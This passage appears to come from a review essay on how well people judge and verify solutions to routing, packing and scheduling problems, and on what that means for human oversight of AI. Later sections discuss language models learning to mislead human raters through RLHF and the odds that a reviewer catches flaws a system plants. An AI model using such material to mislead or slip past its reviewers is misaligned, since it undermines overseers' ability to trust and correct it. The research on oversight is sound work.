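Long solutions written by AI models raise similar difficulties. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects such solutions in medicine, mathematics, coding and other fields, along with some by human experts. Specialists checked the solutions and marked the errors. The collection is mainly for testing how well AI models check solutions. The paper compares the models with one clinician on the medical questions, but one person's results can't show how well people in general would do.

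Recchia and colleagues score whether the checker reaches the right verdict separately from whether the checker finds the actual flaw. A reader can correctly reject a long argument for a bad reason. This is less likely with explicit rules, because a checker who rejects a 3SAT assignment can name the broken clause, and anyone who doubts it can look up the values of its three variables.

### Leaving the check to a program

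People's error rates matter less if a program of a few lines does the check. If the program contains a mistake, the mistake will affect every answer, but the programmer can look for it by running the program on answers with known violations. For 3SAT, the TSP and the knapsack problem, there is little reason to have a person check the rules by hand. (Lean does the same job for formal proofs.)

This only works if the data are right and somebody has written down all the rules. The rules of a textbook problem are complete by definition, but those of a real timetable may not be. Suppose the rules forbid clashes and overcrowded halls, and a solver has to fit the exams into as few days as possible. The solver may give one student three exams in a day, which breaks no written rule. A human planner would have avoided this without thinking, which may be why nobody wrote the rule down. The solver is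 also more likely to break such a rule than a random timetable would be, because spreading out a student's exams can take extra days, which the solver is trying to avoid.

People can also satisfy a check without achieving its purpose. *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) repeated the data-checking comparison with 412 students. Typing everything in twice was again the most accurate method. But whenever students using it made errors, they had made the two sets of entries match each other instead of the paper original, sometimes by adding a new error.

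Even when a program does the lookups, a person still has to judge whether the list of rules is complete. People are bad at noticing omissions, and finding them takes knowledge of exams and students that no single rule contains. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, draws a similar distinction for university mathematics, though without experimental data, between ways of overseeing AI output that take little, bounded effort and ways that need nearly as much competence as producing the work. Testing a timetable against 780 written rules is the first kind. Recognizing that a 781st rule is missing may take someone who could have planned the timetable, although a person who would never have thought to list that rule may still notice in the finished timetable that a student has three exams on Tuesday.

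## Judging which of several finished answers is best

When several answers obey all the rules, somebody has to pick one. This takes no skill if a program has computed each answer's total, but it is harder when people have to judge the answers by eye. Psychologists have studied this mainly with the TSP, by showing people finished routes without their lengths and asking which is shortest.

### Choosing the shortest of four routes

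The largest of these experiments is reported in *Perceived optimality of competing solutions to the Euclidean travelling salesperson problem* (Kyritsis, Gulliver and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 120 unpaid volunteers by email and social media, showed them four routes at a time through the same random points, and asked them to click on the shortest. Each person had 50 trials, ten each with 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 points. The researchers told them to be as quick as possible without choosing carelessly.

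All four routes came from simple heuristics. One always goes to the nearest unvisited point. The other three start with a small loop and add points one at a time, fitting each in where it lengthens the loop least. They differ in which point they add next: the one nearest to the loop, the one farthest from it, or the one that adds the least length.

People chose the shortest of the four routes 47 per cent of the time (with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points), compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The number of points on the route made little difference to their accuracy. Under the standard model of noisy judgments, someone this accurate would pick the better of two routes about 70 per cent of the time, provided the three longer routes are all equally bad.

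Kyritsis and colleagues don't report how much the four routes differed in length, which makes the score hard to interpret. On randomly scattered points, adding the farthest point first tends to give clearly shorter routes than the other three heuristics, so many of the differences were probably more than a per cent or two. But in some trials the difference may have been too small for anyone to see.

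People also made about half of their choices in less than seven seconds, although the four routes together had between 120 and 280 links. The researchers suggest that the score was also low because online experiments are noisy and because people may have found all four routes unimpressive. The statistics imply about 4,230 trials, rather than the 6,000 that 120 people would have completed, so some volunteers seem to have dropped out.

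### A statistical model that did better

The picture contained more information than people used. Kyritsis and colleagues trained a statistical model to recognise the shortest route from three features:

- the number of places where the route crosses itself;
- the area it encloses, leaving out any pockets that internal crossings close off;
- how much its links vary in length.

For each feature, the model used the difference between a route and the average of its three competitors. On routes it hadn't seen before, it was right in 358 of the 373 cases where it labelled a route the shortest, or 96 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives 97 per cent.)

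The paper sets this figure beside people's 47 per cent, but the two come from different tasks. People picked one route out of four, whereas the model judged 846 routes one at a time. Of those routes, 393, or 46 per cent, were the shortest of their set. The 846 routes seem to have been ones that people had clicked on, one for each trial, since 846 is exactly a fifth of 4,230 and the 46 per cent is close to people's success rate. If so, the model was sorting people's right choices from their wrong ones.

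The model would probably still have beaten people at picking the shortest of four routes. It recognised 91 per cent of the shortest routes and wrongly accepted 3 per cent of the others. If those rates applied independently to all four routes in a trial, the model would accept the shortest and reject the other three about 82 per cent of the time. But it had advantages over people, including exact measurements and about 3,400 training examples with the right answers, whereas people had a two-page tutorial with one example.

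The model succeeded without using the lengths, so a person who weighed up the same three features in the right way could have done much better than 47 per cent. Nobody needs such a model in practice, because a program that can count crossings can also add up lengths.

People tended to choose routes with fewer crossings, larger enclosed areas and shorter lengths, but these three features together accounted for only 14 per cent of the variation in their choices. Uneven links, which helped the model, had no clear effect on people's choices. Kyritsis and colleagues rank area as the most important influence, but their figures support crossings at least as strongly, because area alone accounted for 4 per cent of the variation and adding crossings raised this to 13 per cent.

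### Pairs of almost equal length

MacGregor (2017), in *Heuristics for Comparing the Lengths of Completed E-TSP Tours*, studied comparisons between routes much closer in length. Carruthers suggested in a 2015 doctoral thesis that people may be unable to tell which of two routes is shorter. If so, someone revising a route by eye can't be sure that a change has improved it.

MacGregor took ten sets of 10 or 20 points and generated random routes through each until three had nearly the same length, differing by less than 1.5 per cent. Two had no crossings but enclosed different areas, and the third crossed itself. Twenty volunteers compared the routes in pairs. They had ten seconds per pair and were asked to make a snap judgment. MacGregor turned one route in each pair on its side so that people wouldn't notice that the points were the same.

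A second study gave 20 new volunteers more pairs of both kinds. This time they chose by dragging the picture of the shorter route, which reminded them which one to look for.

| Pair | How often people judged the first route shorter | Route that was really shorter |
|---|---|---|
| No crossings, or at least one (first study) | 66% | The one with crossings, in nearly every pair |
| No crossings, or one | 67% | The one with a crossing, in every pair |
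| No crossings, or several | 71% | The one with crossings, in every pair |
| One crossing, or several | 46% | Not stated |
| Smaller area, or larger (first study) | 62% | Not stated |
| Smaller area, or larger (second study) | 66% | Not stated |

People therefore picked the shorter route in only about a third of the pairs that included one route with crossings and one without, which is worse than the half expected from guessing. In the first study, the route with crossings was the shortest of the three in nine of the ten sets. In the second, MacGregor accepted a route with crossings only if it was shorter than its crossing-free partner.

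Most people knew that crossings influenced them. When MacGregor asked the first group how they had decided, 15 of the 20 mentioned crossings, and 13 of those took them as a sign of a longer route. Several crossings had no more effect than one, so people seem to have treated a crossing as a defect that a route either has or lacks. But they didn't all follow the cue. In the first study, individuals judged the crossing route longer in anywhere from 3 to all 20 of the 20 pairs.

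These pairs were unusual because the differences in length were probably too small for anyone to see, so people had only cues such as crossings to judge by, and MacGregor had selected pairs in which the crossing was misleading. The experiments measure how strongly crossings influence people. Judging by crossings failed here but could work well on ordinary routes. Kyritsis and colleagues' model, for instance, did better when it took crossings into account.

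### What a crossing tells you about length

A route that crosses itself can always be made shorter, as the section on drawing routes explained, so a crossing proves that a route isn't the best possible. But that route may still be shorter than the one it's being compared with, which may have worse faults that are harder to see.

The five points used earlier provide an example. A, B, C and D are the corners of a 10-centimetre square, and E lies 1 centimetre inside the middle of side A–B. The route A–E–B–D–C–A uses both diagonals, which cross, and is 48.5 centimetres long. The route A–B–C–E–D–A has no crossings, but it detours from the far side of the square to reach E and is 50.6 centimetres long. Somebody who rejects the first route because it crosses itself therefore picks the longer of the two. Both are much longer than the best route, A–E–B–C–D–A, which is 40.2 centimetres long.

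When two routes go through the same points, a deep notch makes the area smaller and the route longer, so a small area is a poor guide to which route is shorter. In the same example, the best route has only a shallow notch at E and encloses 95 square centimetres. The crossing-free route with the long detour has a deep notch and encloses only 55 but is about 10 centimetres longer. People may associate small areas with short routes because smaller objects tend to have shorter outlines when their shapes are similar.

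### Two papers that seem to agree

Kyritsis and colleagues' findings match MacGregor's only on crossings, although Kyritsis and colleagues describe the two sets of findings as consistent. MacGregor's volunteers tended to judge the route with the smaller area shorter, whereas Kyritsis and colleagues' volunteers tended to choose the one with the larger area. The introduction to the 2022 paper obscures this disagreement by reporting MacGregor's result backwards.

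The two experiments measured area differently, which may account for part of the conflict. MacGregor compared areas only between routes without crossings. Kyritsis and colleagues included routes that cross themselves and left some of the pockets out of those routes' areas, so people who chose the larger area may partly have been avoiding crossings. When they asked ten people about such routes, the answers included "messy" and "looping". Length also varied more in their experiment, and a larger area was a useful sign of a shorter route. In MacGregor's pairs, the lengths were so similar that area was almost no help in telling which route was shorter.

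The 2022 paper also misreads two of MacGregor's percentages. It treats 66 per cent and 91 per cent as success rates at telling which route is shorter, and so presents its own 47 per cent as a much more pessimistic result. The 66 per cent is how often people judged the route with crossings to be longer, which was usually a mistake. The 91 per cent comes from a separate task in which people said which of two routes enclosed the smaller area. MacGregor included that task to check whether people could see differences in area at all, and they clearly could.

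Kyritsis and colleagues then averaged the two numbers, used the average as a starting assumption, and combined it with their own data to get an adjusted success rate of 54 per cent. This adjustment has no sound basis, and 47 per cent is the figure to use. Even with the right numbers, the two experiments would be hard to compare, because random guessing is right half the time on MacGregor's pairs but only a quarter of the time when there are four options.

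### Whether better routes look better

Older experiments asked people how good a route looked, without mentioning length. *The aesthetic appeal of minimal structures* (Vickers, Lee and colleagues, 2006) describes one that Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle published in 1999. It used six layouts of 10 points, with five routes for each layout. One of the five was the shortest possible, and the others were longer by 11 to 18, 21 to 28, 32 to 37, and 41 to 47 per cent. People rated how good a figure each route made, from 1 (good) to 5 (poor). Average ratings got steadily worse as the routes got longer.

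Vickers and colleagues point out that people could have been responding to something other than length. The layouts had unusually regular outlines, and some of the longer routes may have crossed themselves. The longest routes were also about twice as far from the best route as the ones people usually draw.

Their own experiment used 162 routes without crossings, each through 25 points. A third were within 5 per cent of the best route the researchers could find, a third were 10 to 15 per cent longer, and a third were 20 to 25 per cent longer. The researchers kept the unevenness of the layouts nearly constant and separately varied the number of points inside the hull and the number of links between nearest neighbours. In an early draft of the paper, they reported that a route's average attractiveness rating depended mainly on how close its length was to the shortest. Statistical models without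 length fitted the average ratings far worse.

In the published version, Vickers and colleagues report that people appeared to fall into two groups, a split that the averages concealed. Among figures of equal area, one group most liked the one with the shortest outline, and the other the one with the longest. People in the second group would often pick a bad route if they chose the one they found most attractive.

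People may therefore see differences of 10 or 20 per cent in length while missing differences of 1 per cent, as one would expect of any judgment by eye. But the evidence that they see the larger differences is indirect, because it comes from ratings of attractiveness, not length, averaged over many people. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings, so the average can follow length closely even if one person's ratings are unreliable.

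People also have some ability to tell easier problems from harder ones before anyone has drawn a route. Dry and Fontaine (2014), in *Fast and Efficient Discrimination of Traveling Salesperson Problem Stimulus Difficulty*, showed people four sets of unconnected points and asked which they would prefer to solve. People chose the easier sets more often. This ability could help someone decide which problems need extra care, but it doesn't involve comparing finished answers.

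### Do people build better than they judge?

Kyritsis and colleagues call it a paradox that people draw good routes but are poor at choosing between them. If this is right, asking people to judge finished answers could waste their skill at drawing routes. But drawing and choosing were scored on different scales, and converting one score to the other's scale can make people look better at choosing than at drawing.

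When people draw routes, researchers usually score the routes by length, so one that is 1 per cent longer than the shortest possible is an excellent result. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem*, the 2025 talk mentioned earlier, reports that people's routes were within 10 per cent of the shortest for up to 120 points. Kyritsis and colleagues instead scored each choice among finished routes as right or wrong, so choosing a route 1 per cent longer than the shortest on offer earned no credit.

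People would do very badly at drawing routes if drawing were also scored as right or wrong. In the WeChat game, hardly anyone drew the shortest route through 24 points, while Kyritsis and colleagues' volunteers picked the right route nearly half the time with 30 points or more. This comparison isn't fair either, because the volunteers had only four routes to choose from.

Scoring choices by length would be more informative, but it requires the missing gaps in length between the routes. Suppose somebody picks the shortest of four routes 47 per cent of the time and otherwise picks each of the other three equally often. If the routes are 8, 9, 10 and 11 per cent longer than the best possible, the chosen ones will average 9.1 per cent longer, slightly better than the 11 per cent Dry and colleagues found for routes people drew through 70 points. If the routes are 8, 20, 25 and 30 per cent longer,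 the chosen ones will average 17 per cent longer, which is clearly worse, even though the person still picks the shortest route 47 per cent of the time.

People also spend much less time choosing between routes than drawing one. At the pace Dry and colleagues measured, a person would take about a minute and a half to draw a route through 50 points. The volunteers who chose between four such routes often took less than seven seconds. They might have done better by comparing the routes piece by piece.

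People could still be worse at judging answers than at producing them. One plausible reason is that a person can draw a short route by making good local choices, such as joining two neighbouring points, without ever estimating its total length, but to compare two finished routes they have to weigh a saving in one corner against a detour in another.

To find out, researchers would need to give the same people both tasks. MacGregor came close in *Indentations and Starting Points in Traveling Sales Tour Problems* (2012). In one experiment people drew routes, and in another people judged which of two optimal routes through the same points was shorter. One route in each pair had more notches in its outline, but the number of notches had no significant effect on people's judgments. Because both routes were optimal, there was essentially no right answer, and the experiment couldn't measure how well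 people judge length.

No published study seems to have had the same people draw routes and choose between finished ones, with both tasks scored on the same scale. Franco's knapsack experiment gave the same people two tasks, but neither involved comparing finished loads.

Such a study would be easy to run. Each person would draw routes through some sets of points and, for other sets, choose between routes that other people had drawn. Both tasks would have the same time limit and be scored by how much longer the resulting route was than the shortest possible one. The researchers would also have to vary how much the routes on offer differed in length, because choosing can't lead to a bad result if every option is good.

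### When a majority vote makes things worse

If one judge is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several and go with the majority. Suppose 11 people compare two routes, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right when at least six of them are, and the chance of that is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{11-k}\approx 0.75.$$

With 101 judges, the chance rises to about 98 per cent. Voting works here because the judges' mistakes are unrelated and tend to cancel out.

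Now suppose the judges all distrust crossings, and the route with the crossing is the shorter one, as in MacGregor's pairs. If each judge has a 34 per cent chance of being right, the same formula gives a correct majority about 13 per cent of the time. With 101 judges, that falls to less than one time in a thousand. Adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong, yet a near-unanimous vote would look very convincing.

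Most real collections of routes would contain some pairs where the cue helps and some where it misleads. Suppose each judge is right 70 per cent of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 34 per cent of the time on the rest, or 63 per cent overall. A majority vote of 11 judges would be right about 76 per cent of the time, so voting still helps. But adding more judges would raise this only to about 80 per cent, because the majority of a large group would be wrong on almost every pair in the last fifth.

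We can't predict this limit from the judges' 63 per cent accuracy alone, because it also depends on whether different people misjudge the same pairs. Kyritsis and colleagues' data can't show whether they do, because the program drew trials at random from 10,000 sets of routes, and most of the sets it drew probably had only one judge. MacGregor's volunteers all saw the same pairs, but the paper reports averages over many pairs, not votes on each one. Judges may also share cues other than crossings, such as how easy an answer is to understand, which has nothing to do with a route's length.

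A group can pool its knowledge without voting on finished routes. Yi, Steyvers and colleagues (2012) had a computer combine the routes that different people had drawn through the same points, favouring links that many people had drawn. The combined routes were better than most of the individual ones. Nobody judged whole routes by eye, so a shared dislike of messy-looking routes couldn't sway a vote. But if most people had drawn the same bad link, the combined route would probably have included it.

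## People working with answers produced by a machine

Users can doubt an optimization program's answer even when it is the best possible. Most such programs aren't designed to pack the big items first or finish one neighbourhood before starting the next, so their answers may look unlike anything a person would produce. People judging by eye pick the shortest of four routes only 47 per cent of the time, so an answer's appearance could easily affect whether they accept it.

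### Which packing is easier to understand

Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Interpretability*, studied the effect of a solution's appearance while keeping its quality constant. Each problem was to pack as much total size as possible from 7 to 9 items of various sizes into 4 to 6 bins of limited capacity. Participants first solved seven problems themselves, with feedback. They then saw 25 pairs of optimal packings, side by side, and said which packing in each pair was easier to understand. The main results come from 73 people.

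Suppose the bins hold 10 and 8, and the items have sizes 8, 5, 3 and 2. One packing puts 8 and 2 in the larger bin, and 5 and 3 in the smaller. Another puts 5, 3 and 2 in the larger bin, and 8 in the smaller. Both fill the bins completely, so no packing can be better.

The researchers scored every packing on three properties:

- Distance from a greedy rule. The rule starts with the largest bin, keeps adding the largest item that still fits, then moves on to the next bin. The score is the number of item placements to remove or add to turn the packing into the greedy one. In the example, the first packing is the greedy one and scores 0. In the second, the items of sizes 8, 5 and 3 are each in the other bin. That makes three placements to remove and three to add, so it scores 6.
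- Complexity of the bins. The idea is that a bin is simple if it holds few items and is nearly full or nearly empty.
- Disorder of the display. The screen showed a grid with a row for each item and a column for each bin, and the score measures how far these were from being sorted by size. Shuffling the rows changes this score but not the packing.

People tended to prefer the packing with the lower score on each property. The table shows how much the odds of choosing a packing fell when its score was one standard deviation higher than the other's, a typical difference between the pairs. The researchers used the first study, with 73 other people, to refine the measures. They registered their hypotheses and analysis for the second study in advance.

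| Property | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the greedy rule | 33% | 27% |
| Complexity of the bins | 14% | 21% |
| Disorder of the display | 41% | 31% |

The second study's figures imply that if one packing scored higher than another by that amount on all three properties, people would find the lower-scoring one easier about seven times in ten.

The result for bins is the hardest to interpret because the two studies measured rather different things under the same name. Before the second study, the researchers retuned the bin measure to fit the first group's choices, and the penalty for each extra item in a bin went from very heavy to very light.

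In the second study, the measured properties explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in people's choices. Pegler and colleagues think other properties of the packings could explain much of the rest, because 64 of the 73 people were consistent when they compared three packings in pairs, meaning that they never preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. But somebody who tossed a coin for each pair would also be consistent three times in four, so many of the choices may have been close to random.

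The evidence from reaction times is mixed. In the first study, people chose faster when the packings differed more on any of the three properties. In the second, only the difference in distance from the greedy rule had a reliable effect, with choices about 4 per cent faster per standard deviation. The researchers also expected people to look longer at the more complex packing, but webcam recordings showed no sign of this in either study. Webcams track eye movements only roughly, so they could have missed a small effect.

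These experiments measured preference, not accuracy. Nobody had to find an error or decide whether a better packing existed, and neither choice could be wrong. Some people may have picked the tidier picture, or the packing closest to what they would have done themselves. People still preferred greedy packings after the experiments controlled for one visual pattern, the diagonal line of dots that greedy packings tend to form in a sorted grid.

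### Improving a suggested load

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, measured what people do with machine suggestions of known quality. Participants had three minutes to solve each of ten knapsack problems with 18 items. Some also saw a load suggested by a neural network. The suggested loads averaged 72, 80, 84, 88, 90 or 92 per cent of the best possible value, depending on the group. The analysis covers 1,289 people.

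Without suggestions, people's loads averaged 90.9 per cent of the best value. With the weakest suggestions they averaged 89.4 per cent, which is not significantly lower and is more than 17 percentage points better than the suggestions themselves. With the strongest suggestions they averaged 92.6 per cent, about half a point better than the suggestions, and that gain could easily be chance.

People kept the suggestion more often when it was better. When they submitted a different load, it was more likely to be worse than the suggestion when the suggestion was good. This doesn't mean that good suggestions made people careless, because someone who ignored the suggestions and always reached about 90 per cent would also beat most of the weak ones and lose to many of the strong ones.

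People also sometimes submitted loads worth less than the suggestion, which is more surprising, because the screen showed both values and they only had to compare them. Some may have distrusted the machine or preferred their own work. Others may have run out of time, because after three minutes the program submitted whatever items they had selected. If people had always submitted the better of the two loads, the results would have been noticeably higher, especially with the best suggestions.

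Sühr and colleagues also varied pay, but only for people who saw no suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show whether higher pay would stop people from replacing a good suggestion with a worse load. In the group without suggestions, a bonus of 2, 10 or 20 pence for every percentage point above 70 made no significant difference compared with no bonus. How a bonus works may matter more than its size. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 people, a payment scheme designed to discourage excessive reliance on AI advice significantly reduced it. But those people were making the opposite mistake of following advice when their own judgment would have been better.

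### Reviewing schedules and plans

People who review schedules at work often have to change them too, because somebody is ill or a job overruns. In *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)*, Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025) had 28 employees of Terranova, a company that makes software for utilities, repair flawed schedules. Each employee did half of the questions by hand and half with a tool that pointed out improvements, such as moving a job to another worker or swapping two jobs. They answered 54 per cent of the questions correctly by hand and 74 per cent with the tool. The median time per question fell from 368 seconds to 71.

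The comparison favours the tool, because a schedule counted as correct if it passed the tool's own checks. Those checks cover only moves and swaps, so a schedule can pass them and still not be the best, like the minimal vertex covers described earlier. On one question, the tool recommended a schedule that was not the best, and every respondent gave a finishing time that was optimal by the tool's standards. Leigh and colleagues also report that some solutions found by hand were better than the tool's first suggestion. The tool didn't help people choose the best of three finished schedules, although the answer was fairly easy to see from the pictures.

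People also have trouble telling good plans from bad when a language model writes them. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people were given step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. About half of the participants could not edit the plans, and said whether they trusted each one to give a correct outcome. On average, they trusted the flawed plans 87 per cent of the time, as often as the sound ones.

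Trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake. The AI agent that carried out the plans completed one flawed plan correctly about three quarters of the time. Another had an easily overlooked flaw that made it fail every time. It put two currency transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step. More than 80 per cent of people trusted this plan, even though the tutorial had explained the rule.

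The other participants could edit the plans, but their edits did little good overall. The average rating of the plan with two transactions in one step rose from 2 to about 2.3 on a five-point scale, while the ratings of the three sound plans fell from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, which newer models have overtaken, so their results are weak evidence of how often plans are flawed today, but better evidence about the reviewers.

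*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with a conventional solver. Thirty people accepted or rejected plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. The solver's plans were always correct, but people rejected about one in eight of them. Half of the language model's plans were wrong, and people correctly judged 76 per cent of them all.

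An explanation raised that figure to 88 per cent, but the explanation stated whether the plan was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. Anyone who read and believed it would have scored 100 per cent. In another version, people could ask the model to rewrite the plan from a step they chose. They trusted the model slightly more and judged its plans slightly less accurately, though neither difference was statistically significant.

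Having records of an AI system's work doesn't necessarily enable people to check it well. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewed what an AI agent had done on a computer, using its plans, screenshots and written reasoning. They found the material long and repetitive, and missed small errors with large effects. Some also changed their minds about what counted as correct while using the system.

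### How approval could part from correctness

Taken together, these experiments suggest a risk for anyone who relies on human approval. It arises in five steps, and researchers have measured only some of them:

1. People find an answer easier to understand when its structure is familiar. Pegler and colleagues measured this for packings of equal value.
2. People are more likely to approve an answer if they find it easy to understand. This is an inference, because nobody in that experiment approved or rejected anything.
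3. People can't judge quality well enough to correct for this. Experiments have shown this for routes judged by eye, but it needn't hold where a program displays the totals.
4. Reviewers therefore reject some excellent answers that look strange and accept some worse ones that look familiar. This is also an inference. Chen and colleagues did find that people reject correct plans, but not that those plans looked any stranger than the rest.
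5. A system trained on these verdicts learns to produce familiar answers at the expense of better ones. For combinatorial problems, this too is an inference.

Adding a 6-unit bag to the 10-unit knapsack from earlier, and counting only weight, illustrates step 4. The items weigh 6, 5 and 5. The greedy rule puts the 6 in the larger bag and a 5 in the smaller, for a total of 11. The best packing puts both 5s in the larger bag and the 6 in the smaller, for a total of 16. With so few items, it is easy to see that the greedy packing leaves one out. With forty items and ten bags, even the best packing may leave some items out, and a reviewer without the totals might well prefer the packing that follows the familiar rule.

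There is some direct evidence for the last step from outside combinatorial problems. Wen and colleagues report in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human approval can make a language model's answers more convincing to people without making them correct more often. Chen and colleagues raise the same concern about plans, but their experiment involved no training.

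Sühr and colleagues projected what might happen if a company trained each new model on the loads people submitted with the previous model's help. If the first model reached 72 per cent of the best value, people using it would submit loads worth about 89 per cent. The next model would match that, people would improve on it a little, and the process would settle at about 92 per cent. The researchers didn't retrain any model on people's loads, and their projection assumes that each model perfectly matches the average quality of people's loads.

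In that projection, learning from people helps at first, because people improve on weak suggestions. The experiment didn't include suggestions better than 92 per cent on average. But a standard program can easily find the best load for 18 items, which nobody can improve on. A successor that learned from people's edits to that program's answers could only stay as good or get worse.

Preferring familiar answers can be reasonable, because the greedy rule often comes close to the best answer and resemblance to it can therefore indicate quality. Resemblance is least reliable on problems where the greedy rule does badly, which are also the problems people find hardest and where a machine's help would be most useful. A strange answer may also break an unwritten rule, as when a timetable gives a student three exams in one day. Reviewers therefore have good reason to check a strange answer more closely,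 but not to reject it on appearance alone.

### Choosing the best answer that people can follow

Familiarity and quality don't have to conflict, because when several answers are equally good, a solver can return the one people find easiest to follow. Pegler and colleagues generated 20,000 random packing problems, of which 13,269 were suitable and had at least two different best packings. To find the packings for each problem, they had a solver find one best packing, ruled it out, and ran the solver again. They repeated this until the next packing had a lower total or they had 100 packings.

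They suggest doing the same in practice, breaking ties by how close a packing is to the greedy rule and how simple its bins are. This takes extra computing time but doesn't lower the total. Sorting the display is even simpler because it leaves the packing unchanged, and disorder had the largest effect on people's preferences in both studies.

Exact ties may be less common in other kinds of problem. The item sizes in these problems were all multiples of 5 and the bin capacities multiples of 10, which makes equal totals likely. However, two different routes through randomly placed points will almost never have the same length. A route planner could still choose the easiest route to follow among those within, say, 1 per cent of the shortest, but somebody would have to decide how much extra distance is acceptable.

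Pegler and colleagues haven't tested whether people work better with the packings they prefer. They propose giving people tasks such as checking the limits, finding errors or adapting a packing when the requirements change. An experimenter could, for instance, overfill one bin in some packings and see whether people notice it more often when the other bins are sorted and close to what the greedy rule would produce. The overfull bin might stand out more in a tidy packing, but the tidiness could also lead people to check less carefully.

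## The argument that checking is easier than producing

Many plans for supervising advanced AI depend on people being able to judge work they couldn't have produced themselves. Jan Leike has defended this idea in detail, first while working at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it and called this "a really general principle that holds across many, many domains".

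### Where the plans rely on it

The claim already matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models. People rate a model's answers or say which of two is better. A second model learns to predict these judgments, and the first is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, acknowledges that this works only if people can judge the answers accurately. The three thought people were still fairly good at this, but expected models to take on work much harder to judge, such as a large codebase where a reviewer has to find every flaw.

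Their longer-term plan relies more heavily on the claim. AI systems would do most of the alignment research, and human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing it. The stated reason is that evaluating such research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with help from other AI systems. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) repeated the claim "in particular for alignment research".

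Leike's fullest defence is *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). It relies more on examples from ordinary life than on complexity theory, but the argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Some problems have answers that are hard to find but quick to check.
2. The work that people want AI systems to do is like that.
3. A person checking a realistic amount of this work is close enough to the quick checker of the theory.
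4. So people can supervise systems that outperform them.

### What complexity theory supports

Complexity theory supports the claim that some answers are hard to find but quick to check, if P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei gives the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid can take many attempts but checking a finished grid is trivial.

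The Sudoku check shows only that an answer obeys the rules, not that it is the best possible. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, makes a broader objection in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. NP is by definition a class of problems whose answers are easy to check, so the belief that P and NP differ implies only that checking is easier than producing among those problems.

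Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, since it can just print a single word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly report, for every program, whether it halts. For example, a program could work through every possible proof in arithmetic and stop if it finds a contradiction. To know whether that program halts, a checker would have to know whether arithmetic contains a contradiction.

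The comparison in this example is uneven, because the producer chooses which program to write while the checker must handle any program. One reader commented on the post that trivial programs are also trivial to check, because a program with no loops or recursion must halt.

Checking a yes/no claim is never harder than answering the question, provided the checker can choose what counts as evidence, because the checker can always ignore the evidence and work out the answer afresh. That fallback doesn't help a supervisor who turned to an AI system because they couldn't work out the answer.

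### Sending back what the checker can't follow

A more practical reply is that a supervisor doesn't have to judge every answer. Someone who asks for a program that halts, and receives the one that looks for contradictions, can tell the producer to try again. Another comment under Wentworth's post notes that checking, in complexity theory, means checking a proof of the claim. The producer in Wentworth's example offers no proof, and a checker can send back any program whose proof is too hard to follow.

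An example in the same thread shows how much this can help. Multiplying two primes is easy, but recognising that a number is the product of two primes can be hard. Somebody who sees only 8,633 might have to try dividing it by the 24 primes from 2 to 89. If the producer also supplies the factors, 89 and 97, the checker only needs to multiply them and do a few small divisions to confirm that both are prime. Supplying the factors takes the producer no extra work, because the producer started with them.

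Sending work back has a bigger downside when a true claim has no short proof. A solver may have found the shortest route through 200 towns without being able to show briefly that it is the shortest. A checker who accepts only what they can confirm must either settle for the weaker claim that the route is valid and has a certain length, or reject the best possible answer. Leike accepts this kind of loss. If a model wrote code that depended on a number being prime and could give no evidence that it was, Leike would throw the code out even though the model might be right. People might then have to use something much less efficient.

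The strategy also assumes that people notice when they haven't understood something. A commenter on a later post by Wentworth, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, argues that reviewers can send back work they are unsure about, so the danger is work they are wrongly sure about. The commenter thinks good reviewers rarely make this mistake. In the experiment on everyday plans described earlier, however, people trusted flawed plans as often as sound ones, though they were not professional reviewers.

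### When somebody is trying to hide a flaw

A defender of Wentworth's post argued that everyday checking is easy only because nobody has to catch everything. If reviewers faced the death penalty for missing a problem in a paper, the defender said, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The optimist replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if errors carried the same penalty. The optimist thought people can delegate work as long as anyone who cheats runs a meaningful risk of getting caught.

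The risk of getting caught gives more protection when cheating requires more flaws. Suppose a reviewer catches 40 per cent of planted flaws, each independently of the others. A system that plants ten flaws has a 99 per cent chance of getting caught at least once, but a system that plants only one escapes detection 60 per cent of the time. The risk therefore deters repeated cheating much better than it prevents a single disaster.

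The two sides also disagreed about what evidence could settle the matter. The optimist had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody had pointed them out. The defender replied that people would mostly miss the cases that are hard to recognise, so not having seen any proves little. The optimist proposed studying tasks where the truth can be demonstrated even if people fail to recognise it. For instance, someone who claims that a program has a security hole can prove it by breaking in. Combinatorial problems have the same advantage, because a solver can later show whether the answer a person accepted was the best.

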